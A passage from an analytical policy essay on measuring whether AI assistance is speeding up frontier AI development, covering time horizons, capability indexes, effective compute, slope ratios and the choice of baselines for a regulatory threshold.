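*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where frontier models stood in 2025, and the topics of those tasks are public. A developer could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps unintentionally. Six years of data and similar results elsewhere are good evidence for the trend, but a rule would judge one company on its last model or two, for which there are the least data.

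METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The added tasks raise the limit of what can be measured, but at that pace models will reach the new limit too.

### The scale decides the answer

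Suppose that a model's horizon is one hour and doubles every four months, with no change of pace for three years.

| Year | Horizon | Gain that year, in doublings | Gain that year, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | – |
| 1 | 8 hours | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 64 hours | 3 | 56 |
| 3 | 512 hours | 3 | 448 |

When progress is measured in doublings, on a logarithmic scale, its rate is constant, so a rule against doubling the rate never applies. The same rule applies every year if progress is measured in hours, on a linear scale, because the rate then rises eightfold annually.

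The same choice arises with an index. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, and Epoch estimated when it launched the index that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. By that conversion, the developer's usual gain of 10 points a year multiplied its horizon by 4, and its gain of 20 points in the faster year multiplied it by 16. If its earlier model had a two-hour horizon, a normal year would have added 6 hours and the faster year added 30. Progress that year was therefore twice the usual rate in index points and five times the usual rate in hours.

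The usual argument for a logarithmic scale is that past progress forms a nearly straight line on it. METR fitted exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves to data on models from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. A bend in the line is therefore at least a sign that something has changed. Effective compute, which Anthropic uses to illustrate its threshold, also grows by multiplication, so it should be measured on a logarithmic scale too.

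This argument shows which scale describes the past most simply, but a rule-maker may care about something else. If the danger depends on the longest project a model can finish unaided, going from 64 hours to 512 matters more than going from 1 to 8, and a rule triggered only by bends in the logarithmic trend would allow steady exponential growth forever. The logarithmic scale could also raise false alarms. The METR note mentions an argument that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a general AI able to do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon. That could happen without any speedup in research, for instance if going from one-year to two-year projects required fewer new skills than going from one hour to two.

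### General ability or the ability to do AI research

A rule about the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI has reason to measure research ability, because a successor that is better only at describing photographs will not speed up development of the next model. A general index can also understate a large gain in one field. Epoch publishes separate indexes for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, but a narrow index uses fewer tests, so it is noisier and easier to train for.

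Research ability is also the hardest thing to score. Anthropic used to rely on a suite of automated AI research tasks to show that its models fell short, but Mythos Preview did so well that the company no longer counts the suite as evidence. The skills that models still lack are mostly matters of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A test on which every model scores zero is as uninformative as a saturated one, because a model that nearly succeeds gets the same score as one that is nowhere close.

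Models are easiest to train on tasks that a computer can grade, and benchmarks consist mainly of such tasks, so an index built from benchmarks may rise faster than the ability to do research. In November 2026, METR warned that Anthropic's index might overstate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a broader case from OpenAI's records of its own work. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than would be expected from extrapolating METR's chart.

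A general index is the most defensible choice for the size test, provided that someone other than the developer runs it on benchmarks fixed in advance. It can express a rate, and no single test dominates it. A software engineering index and a set of judgement tasks would make a useful early warning that triggers a duty to report rather than an order to stop. Time horizons are useful as a cross-check and for explanation to the public, as long as the rule specifies how to score cheating and ignores results above the ceiling. Single benchmarks suit rules that set a fixed pass mark for a dangerous skill, such as writing exploits, regardless of the rate of progress.

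## Converting gains into effective compute

A capability index can show that a successor model gained 20 points in a year, but not how many of those points came from extra chips. Effective compute is an attempt to separate the two. The formula is

E = C × A

Effective compute, E, is training compute, C, multiplied by A, the algorithmic efficiency of the developer's method compared with a reference method. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, and the reference method would have needed four times as many to produce an equally good model, then A is 4 and E is 4 × 10²⁶.

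A developer knows C fairly exactly from its own records, though outsiders often have to guess it. Researchers have to infer A from how well models perform, and their choice of method can change the estimate severalfold.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

One approach is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute a developer needs to reach it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for text prediction, using more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It fitted a formula in which a model's errors fall as model size, training data and calendar year increase, and it counted the improvement associated with calendar year as algorithmic progress. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. The 95% interval for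 the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to yearly gains between about 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. The result may depend on the test, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out, because performance has to be measured on a particular benchmark.

Researchers can also work backwards from index scores. They estimate how many points extra compute adds when the method stays the same, subtract those points, and credit the rest to better methods. For example, the developer whose model went from 100 to 120 points also doubled its training compute. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, a 20-point gain is worth 10^(20/15), or about 22 times the compute. The doubling accounts for a factor of 2, so A must have grown about 11-fold. The result changes a lot with the assumed value of compute:

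| Points added by ten times the compute | Growth in E implied by a 20-point gain | Growth in A, after removing the doubled compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100× | 50× |
| 15 | 22× | 11× |
| 20 | 10× | 5× |

The middle row is close to the value that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes from Epoch's data, but that value is hard to estimate. In their 2025 work on the capability index, Ho and colleagues estimated it from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe. Two generations implied that efficiency grew four- or fivefold a year and the third implied twentyfold, a difference they could not explain.

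Some improvements come after the main training run, such as teaching a finished model to reason at length before it answers. Researchers express these as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to get the same improvement without the new technique. If a technique adds 5 points and ten times the compute adds 15, its compute-equivalent gain is 10^(5/15), or about 2.2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times the compute of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

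Such gains overlap, so multiplying them overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements to the design and training of language models, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

### What a doubled rate requires

In Anthropic's illustration, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so doubling the overall rate means effective compute (E) grows 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold. If compute still triples, efficiency has to grow 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, doubling the overall rate through better methods alone requires three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

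The requirement changes if the developer buys chips at a different rate:

| Growth in compute that year | Growth in efficiency needed to reach 81× | Pace of algorithmic progress, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81× | 4 times |
| 3× | 27× | 3 times |
| 9× | 9× | 2 times |
| 27× | 3× | Unchanged |

In the last row, the developer passes the size test although its methods improve at the same rate as before. The conversion helps most in this case, because a regulator can see from C alone that the acceleration came from a larger training run.

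Suppose compute normally grows c-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency a-fold. If compute growth stays the same, doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithmic progress to run at 2 + ln c / ln a times its normal speed. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is only a rough guide to training compute, but with c = 4 and a = 3, the required speed is 3.3 times normal. With c = 3 and a = 10, it is 2.5 times. The required speedup is therefore smaller when algorithms already account for most of the progress.

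### AlphaEvolve in days of progress

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests variations of computer code, had sped up the training of its Gemini models. The agent found a better way to break up a large matrix multiplication, which made that routine 23% faster and cut total training time by about 1%.

If training now takes 99% of the compute it used to, A has risen by a factor of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. When efficiency triples every year, this gain equals ln 1.01 / ln 3 of a year, or a little over three days of ordinary progress. A developer that had to raise its efficiency 27-fold instead of threefold would need about 220 more improvements of this size within the year. By the same calculation, the 11% speedup from Karpathy's agent equals about five weeks of progress.

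Finding 220 such improvements would be harder than the multiplication suggests. The figures imply that the routine AlphaEvolve sped up took about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce "growth spurts" for this reason. AI may quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to test, after which progress slows because those parts are near their limits or the other parts take up most of the time.

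AlphaEvolve's gain also shows how AI's contribution can be counted in C instead of A. The improved routine probably does the same arithmetic in less time. If so, training the model takes as many operations as before and, strictly speaking, A has not changed. C rises instead, because the company's chips get through more operations each day. A regulator who subtracted C as "the chips the developer bought" would therefore also subtract AlphaEvolve's contribution.

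A drafter can avoid this by measuring C as the rated speed of the chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Then, if the developer gets more out of the same chips, the gain counts towards A. The choice makes little difference for a 1% saving, but it could matter a great deal if AI agents took over the software that keeps a data centre's chips in use.

### How far the estimates diverge

The traditional estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other sources with similar estimates, including a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Estimates that cover newer models or improvements after pre-training are mostly higher.

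Anson Ho, a lead author of both the 2024 study and the index paper, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Published estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess, including improvements after pre-training, was tenfold a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls once some model has reached that score. For each score on a public index, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Averaging the slopes with subjective weights gave a 60-fold reduction per year, while taking the median gave 16-fold.

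If compute triples every year, each estimate gives a different meaning to "double the rate":

| Source | Yearly growth in A | What the estimate covers | Growth in E that counts as double the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, on text prediction | About 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 81× |
| Ho and colleagues, on the capability index | About 6× (range 1–50×) | Frontier models | 324× (9–22,500×) |
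| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | About 10× (range 2–50×) | All training, including after pre-training | 900× (36–22,500×) |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 2,304–32,400× |

A statute that set the limit at 81-fold growth would in effect adopt the first row. On Ho's best guess, a normal year brings 30-fold growth, but on MIRI's higher figure it brings 180-fold, and a developer would break the limit without speeding up at all. A statute would do better to name a procedure and apply it to both the baseline and the year in question, so that any constant error affects both.

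Estimates disagree partly because some measure how followers catch up and others measure progress at the frontier. A company that follows the leader can train a small model on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the model it copied with 3% of the training compute. This saving depends on somebody having built the larger model first. Catch-up estimates are useful for predicting how soon a dangerous ability will spread, but a threshold on the developer at the frontier should be based on the rate of progress there.

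Sparse data explain much of the rest. MIRI's slopes ran from about twofold a year at one score to almost 30,000-fold at another, and a commenter took this spread as evidence that the method is unreliable. Removing two models that used unusually large amounts of compute changed the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, so the high result does not depend on those two. MIRI expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, which is wide enough to include almost any estimate a developer or regulator might defend.

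The 2024 study assumed in its statistical models that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Ho acknowledges that this is false, and that a correction proposed by Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, could cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Public estimates also describe the field as a whole, whereas the rule would apply to one company. A frontier developer may keep its best methods secret, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes, so its A can grow at a different rate from everyone else's.

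Another difficulty is that A includes better data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) cites, among other evidence, the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, which he puts at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI laboratories. Ho finds the argument at least partly convincing. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and at tenfold a year the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. If Millidge is right, a developer can buy a large part of what the formula counts as algorithmic efficiency. The developer in the running example bought a large new body of data in the same year, so some of its 11-fold gain in A may have come from that purchase.

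### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula treats C and A as independent, so a method twice as efficient on a small training run is also twice as efficient on a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models of a modern design, undoing one improvement at a time, and measuring how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. The 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over about a decade by extrapolating its trend.

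To account for the gap, they compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to 2023 training budgets gave a 352-fold advantage. They then added a better rule for balancing model size against training data, which also helps more at large scale. Together, the two changes made up 88% of all the progress they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

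This matters for a threshold because a developer can raise its measured efficiency by buying chips. Suppose a method is 10 times as efficient as the reference at 10²⁵ operations and 20 times as efficient at 10²⁶. A developer that moves from the smaller run to the larger one with the same method multiplies C by 10 and doubles A, which looks like progress in methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how researchers can mistake the growing benefit of one old idea for a steady supply of new ones.

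The choice of reference method can determine whether a measurement shows any progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A rule should therefore use the developer's previous method as the reference and compare the two methods at one fixed amount of compute.

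The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but limited. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on very small models, and Ho objects that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. He also points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. Both effects are probably real, and either one would make A an unreliable measure of new ideas.

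### Compute outside the training run

C counts only the operations in the final training run, but developers use most of their research compute on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs in 2024. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute one year and 200 the next, and uses 10 on the final run each year. C has not changed, so the formula attributes the whole gain to better methods, even if the developer found those methods only because it could run about twice as many experiments.

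In the running example, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, so doubling it adds about 4.5. Yet without the extra compute, the developer would have gained 13 points less. The other 8.5 points could come from improvements that its staff and AI agents found because they had more chips for testing ideas.

Researchers don't yet know how much algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. Whitfill and a co-author tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for missing compute from how laboratories responded to changes in relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest two other methods: randomly varying the staff and compute that research teams get, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If experiments turn out to be the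 main constraint, a regulator who controlled only for training compute would attribute to AI assistance gains that came from buying more chips for experiments.

Inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer questions, is also missing from C. A model that reasons for longer usually scores higher, so its developer can raise its index score without more training. The formula then counts this as a gain in efficiency, although the developer or its customers pay for the extra computation every time somebody uses the model. A rule could address this by testing the old model and its successor under the same spending limit per task.

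### Whether the conversion makes a threshold workable

Effective compute makes a threshold partly workable because it can show how much of a gain came from a larger training run. Suppose a developer's index score rises by 20 points after it increases its training compute tenfold. If that much compute is worth 15 points, better methods account for the other 5, which corresponds to a 2.2-fold gain in A. If efficiency normally triples each year, this gain doesn't suggest that AI has sped up research, and the regulator can close the case without asking whether people or AI did the work. The regulator should still check for a surge in the inputs that C leaves out, in case extra experiments or purchased data are masking a slowdown elsewhere.

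The conversion cannot show whether AI or people raised A. If efficiency grows 27-fold, the formula gives the same answer whether AI agents or newly hired researchers found the improvements. Cunningham and colleagues list the share of technical advances produced by AI among the figures that companies could usefully publish. Without that kind of evidence, a regulator has no basis for dividing the 27-fold gain between AI and people.

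A developer could measure A much better than outsiders can. It knows its own compute, and it could retrain last year's recipe and this year's on the same data budget and compare them, much as Gundlach and colleagues did with old and new designs. The difficulty is choosing the size of the test. A test at a hundredth of full scale is affordable but may miss improvements that appear only in large runs. A full-scale test would detect them, but the developer would have to pay for a second frontier training run to produce a model it already knows is out of date.

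## Setting the baseline rate of progress

The developer in the running example gained 20 points in a year, which counts as fast only because it used to gain 10. A gain on a capability index means little unless it is compared with what models usually gain, so anyone who sets a limit of 15 points is already assuming some normal yearly gain. A rule needs to state that baseline rate, and its drafter has to decide which years and whose models to base it on.

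### Which years, and whose models

A frozen baseline is the rate of progress between two fixed dates, like the 2024 pace in OpenAI's policy. A rolling baseline is the rate over the most recent period, such as the previous twelve months. Either can measure progress in the developer's own best models or in the best models in the industry.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a gain crosses the threshold. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 150.0 in November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) and 162.5 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5), a gain of 12.5 points in 197 days, or about 23 points a year. The table compares this pace with four baselines. The frozen rate comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used a slightly different edition of the index, and the other three are calculated from the September data.

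| Baseline | Normal rate, in points a year | Anthropic's pace, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen: industry's best models, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Own record: Anthropic's best models, June 2024 to November 2025 | 14.0 | 1.7 |
| Industry trend since September 2024 | 14.2 | 1.6 |
| Rolling: Anthropic's best models over the previous twelve months | 15.7 | 1.5 |

Only the frozen baseline puts Anthropic past a doubling, and it does so mainly because the whole industry sped up in 2024.

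The own-record row also doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching up with the industry. Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the industry's trend line when it came out, and Fable 5 was half a point above it. A company that kept pace with the industry would have gained 7.7 points, so nearly 5 of the 12.5 points were catching up. Catching up is easier than leading because a follower can copy published methods, and a rule that compares a developer only with its own past will sometimes count catching up as acceleration.

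An industry baseline has worse problems than a developer's own record. A developer well behind the leaders could double its pace with AI agents and stay below the threshold for a year or more. If all the leading developers adopt AI agents at the same time, the industry's rate rises too, and none of them stands out. A competitor's surprise release could also suddenly change a developer's legal position. For a rule about feedback loops inside one company, the company's own record is the better baseline, with the industry trend used to check whether the company is only catching up.

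### The slope ratio, step by step

The slope ratio is the recent rate of progress on a capability index divided by the earlier rate. Anthropic adopted it in April 2026, adapting the approach that Ho and colleagues had used on their own index. The calculation has five steps:

1. Score each model on the index, and keep only its best configuration (the setting for reasoning length and effort at which it scores highest).
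2. Drop every model that failed to beat all the developer's earlier ones. The models that remain are the frontier.
3. Choose a breakpoint, the model or date that separates the earlier period from the recent one.
4. Fit a straight line to the scores on each side, which gives two slopes in points a year.
5. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

Suppose the running example's developer released models scoring 70, 80, 90 and 100 at yearly intervals, then the successor at 120. It also released a cheap model scoring 85 just after the one that scored 90, and step 2 removes it. With the breakpoint at the model that scored 100, the earlier slope is 10 and the later one is 20, so the ratio is 2.0 and the developer has exactly doubled its pace. With the breakpoint one model earlier, the later line fits 90, 100 and 120, so its slope is 15 and the ratio is 1.5, well short of a doubling.

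Epoch chose the breakpoint by testing 5,000 candidate dates and keeping the one at which two lines fit the scores most closely. This keeps interested parties from choosing the date. However, Epoch excluded the first and last tenth of the dates because each line needs some points to fit. The procedure therefore cannot place a break at the newest model, and a regulator usually wants to know whether that model broke the trend.

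Anthropic instead placed the breakpoint by hand at each of the three models before Claude Mythos Preview, and got ratios of later to earlier slope between 1.86 and 4.3. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the two extremes. The rate went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The earlier slopes are almost the same, so nearly all the difference between the ratios comes from the later ones. The slope of 67.4 covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

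A threshold of 2 falls inside Anthropic's range, so the company could have passed or failed the size test depending on which of the three breakpoints it chose. It has little reason to prefer any of them.

Anthropic tested the ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and it refitted the index 100 times on random samples of 80% of the benchmarks to get error bars. It found the ratio relatively stable when it removed data, yet concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. These two statements are compatible only if "relatively stable" means that the bend never disappeared. Anthropic also ran a walk-forward analysis, refitting the index at each past release date using only the data available then. This check should matter most to a regulator because it shows whether the method would have raised an alarm at each launch, but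 Anthropic publishes no figures from it.

The company uses the ratio mainly to rule out acceleration. It argues that if overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up. This holds only when progress from other sources is steady. In the lean year described earlier, a slope ratio would have looked normal even though AI had doubled the developer's progress.

### Measuring the distance from the trend

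A simpler calculation, which needs no breakpoint, is to extend the old trend line to the new model's release date and measure how far above it the model lies.

Anthropic made this comparison when it released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, nine days after Mythos Preview. It conceded that Opus 4.7 trailed the restricted Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). A line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, so it arrived about five months early (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 of a year). Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the line, which is less than a month of progress and within the error bars.

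The distance is a steadier measure than the ratio because it does not divide by a short gap. The table shows how much this matters by changing only the date of Mythos Preview and keeping its score the same. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February and announced the model on 7 April, and it could have waited until June. The later line starts from the old line's value at the release of Opus 4.6.

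| Date assigned to Mythos Preview | Days after Opus 4.6 | Slope ratio | Months ahead of the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February (first internal use) | 19 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| 7 April (announcement) | 61 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 7 June (imagined delay) | 122 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

A developer that can choose its announcement date can therefore cut a slope ratio from 3.6 to 1.8 by waiting two months. The distance also shrinks, but much less. The February row is an upper limit because the early version may have scored lower than the finished model.

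The middle row gives 3.6, while Anthropic's figure for the same breakpoint was 4.3. They differ because the index changed. The line through the models up to Opus 4.6 had a slope of 15.7 in the Mythos Preview figures and 13.6 in the figures for Opus 4.7, presumably because Anthropic had updated the underlying scores. A statute that fixed the baseline at "15.7 points a year" would have been out of date in nine days. A statute should instead fix the dates and the procedure, and require the rate to be recalculated each time on the same version of the index as the new model's score.

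Mythos Preview looks more ordinary compared with the rest of the industry. Epoch's index had no official score for it, but outside estimates put it at about 161, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch's later trend line is at 159.6 for that week, with a 90% range of 156.7 to 164.2 for the next leading model. The outside estimate is converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it is not an independent test, but it fits Todd's suggestion that Anthropic had been lagging and may have caught up.

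A single measurement of a developer's lead over its old trend line cannot distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace. After a one-off jump, the lead stays the same, but if the developer's rate of progress doubles, the lead grows by a month every month. A rule that uses this lead should therefore measure it at least twice. Opus 4.7 did not provide a second measurement because it was not Anthropic's strongest model.

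### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch's analysis of 2024 is a good check on a size threshold, because AI research assistance almost certainly did not cause the large acceleration it describes. Epoch fitted two joined lines to the 17 models that led the industry between December 2021 and December 2025. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The leading score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85. Two lines fitted better than one in about 90% of resampled datasets on one standard criterion, and in about 80% on a stricter one.

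AI assistance was slight at the time. Even at the start of 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code. The acceleration coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

A size test with a threshold of 1.75 and no attribution test would have penalised the industry for finding a better way to train models. A threshold of 2 would have avoided this by a small margin, though Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1. The result also depends on the method. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later scores, and the best was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. By September 2026 those lines rose at 14 and 6 points a year, a ratio of about 2.2, above the threshold of 2. On METR's time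 horizons the speedup was only about 40%, and it came in October 2024.

If a rule about AI building AI had raised an alarm in 2024, the alarm would have been false. This is the best historical argument for adding an attribution test.

Several curves that bend smoothly upwards also predicted the scores well. If progress follows such a curve, the later slope is steeper than the earlier one wherever the breakpoint falls, and the slope ratio grows as the two periods move apart. A developer could then cross the threshold without any change in how it works. The result also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, but did find acceleration on the other three measures, which concentrate on easily graded programming and mathematics.

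### How a rolling baseline hides acceleration

A rolling baseline adjusts to AI-driven acceleration just as it adjusts to any other change in the pace of progress, which is a problem for a threshold meant to detect that acceleration. A drafter might still be tempted to use one after the events of 2024, because comparing 2026 with 2023 seems unfair once everybody agrees that reasoning models raised the normal pace.

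Suppose a developer gains 10 points a year until AI assistance starts raising that rate by 30% each year. One rule compares each year's gain with the original 10 points, while another compares it with the average gain over the previous three years.

| Year | Points gained | Ratio to frozen baseline | Ratio to three-year rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
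| 2 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 3.7 | 1.7 |

The pace reaches twice the frozen baseline in year 3. The rolling ratio levels off at about 1.65 and stays there as long as the acceleration continues, because the baseline grows as fast as the gains do. A steady acceleration below about 44% a year would never reach a twofold threshold. If the pace then settles at 37 points a year, the rolling ratio falls back to 1.0 within three years, and a developer moving at 3.7 times its original speed counts as normal under the rule. A one-year window would be worse, since the pace would have to double within a single year to reach the threshold.

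The choice of baseline has started to matter in practice. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index and lies on the newer trend line that Mythos Preview began. A regulator who had refitted the baseline to include Mythos Preview would call Opus 5 unremarkable, while one who had kept the older line would find that Anthropic was still ahead of it. The attribution test is meant to determine whether AI assistance explains any of that lead, but with a rolling baseline no one would see a lead to test.

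A frozen baseline can become too low. The industry's rate of progress since April 2024 is 1.85 times the earlier rate, so if a rule had frozen the earlier rate and set a twofold threshold, a year about 8% faster than the current rate would trigger it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy partly solves this by using as its baseline the fastest rate sustained over an extended period without significant AI contributions. That baseline can rise when people find a better method, but it should not rise because of AI.

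It is difficult to decide when the qualifying period ends. On Epoch's figures, a baseline ending in April 2024 sets the threshold at about 17 points a year, and one ending in December 2025 sets it at about 31. Anthropic's policy gives no date, and its engineers relied on AI much more at the end of 2025 than at the start of the year. A statute could settle this by adding a period to the baseline only after the regulator finds that AI assistance contributed little to progress during it. The developer would then have a reason to produce evidence about what caused its gains, because without it the threshold would stay low.

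### How much data makes a trend, and which models count

Eight models over several years make a fairly good baseline, because the scores lay close to a line. The recent period is much harder to measure. Suppose each model's score typically strays 2 points from the underlying trend, in either direction. A slope drawn between two models then has a typical error of 2√2 / T points a year, where T is the gap between them in years:

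- two months apart: about 17 points a year, more than the normal rate itself
- six months apart: about 6 points a year
- twelve months apart: about 3 points a year

If the normal rate is 14 points a year, distinguishing a doubled rate of 28 from it takes about five months, by the usual standard of two standard errors. A 50% speedup would take about ten months to detect. These times assume a standard error of 2 points on each measurement, which is a mild assumption because Epoch's 90% range in April 2026 runs from 2.9 points below the line to 4.6 above it. A sensible minimum basis for an order to stop training would be a recent period of at least a year that includes at least three frontier models.

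Waiting a year to measure progress is riskier when progress is faster, because a developer running at double speed makes two years of ordinary progress in that time. The drafter can reduce this risk by basing a reporting duty on a shorter measurement period, since a false alarm would only produce paperwork.

Counting models can make a burst of releases look like faster progress. To address this, Epoch repeated its analysis with a score for every day, interpolating linearly between releases, so that a developer that released five small upgrades in a month would not get five times the weight. Its main findings did not change.

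Unreleased models have a larger effect. Opus 4.7 never entered Anthropic's frontier series because Mythos Preview, a restricted model, had scored higher nine days earlier. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. With both public releases left out of the calculation, Anthropic could not tell from its frontier for months whether the jump at Mythos Preview had begun a new trend. A rule that counted only publicly available models would have taken Opus 4.7 as the next point after Opus 4.6, giving a slope ratio of about 1.4 on Anthropic's figures, compared with 3.6 for Mythos Preview.

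A threshold on AI research assistance has to count unreleased models, because a company's researchers can use a model months before customers do, and its most advanced internal models are the ones that could help build the next model. According to Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found a higher ratio than the company's latest published one, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

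Including secret models requires a rule for dating them and a duty to disclose. Outsiders cannot place a secret model on a trend line, and a developer could delay scoring a strong one to make recent progress look slower. The statute could require the developer to score every model within a few weeks of its first wide internal use, and to date it from that use. Baseline models would need to be dated the same way. If the old models were dated by announcement and the new ones by internal use, every recent model would appear to arrive early, and the slope ratio would rise even if progress had not sped up.

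## Deciding when to test: forecasts before training and checks afterwards

Even a developer that tests every model within weeks of its first internal use learns late how much AI assistance contributed. Engineers use model N to build model N+1, so the developer can see how much N helped only after testing N+1, and by then engineers are probably using N+1 to build N+2.

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it noted that any AI help behind the upward bend in its trend line must have come from earlier models, and that Mythos Preview's effect on its successors was still unknown. This was one of its four reasons for concluding that the bend did not show AI doubling the company's pace. The observation is correct, but it only rules out Mythos Preview as the cause of the bend. Earlier models might have caused it, and Mythos Preview might cause the next one.

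Suppose a developer gains 10 points per generation without AI help, and its threshold is 20. AI help adds 1 point to the first successor, 3 to the second, 9 to the third and 27 to the fourth, so the total gains are 11, 13, 19 and 37. The third successor passes the size test because its gain of 19 is below the threshold, but it then becomes the developer's new assistant and adds 27 points to the fourth.

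A drafter can partly correct for this by applying the finding to the developer instead of to a model. If N measurably sped up the work on N+1, and N+1 is a better assistant than N, the regulator has good reason to expect at least as much help with N+2, unless chips are now the bottleneck or easy improvements are running out. The finding still comes a generation late, so a regulator that wants to act sooner has to test before or during the training run.

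### Forecasting a jump before the run

Developers can forecast a planned model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and developers average this over a large sample. As training compute grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law, often written as

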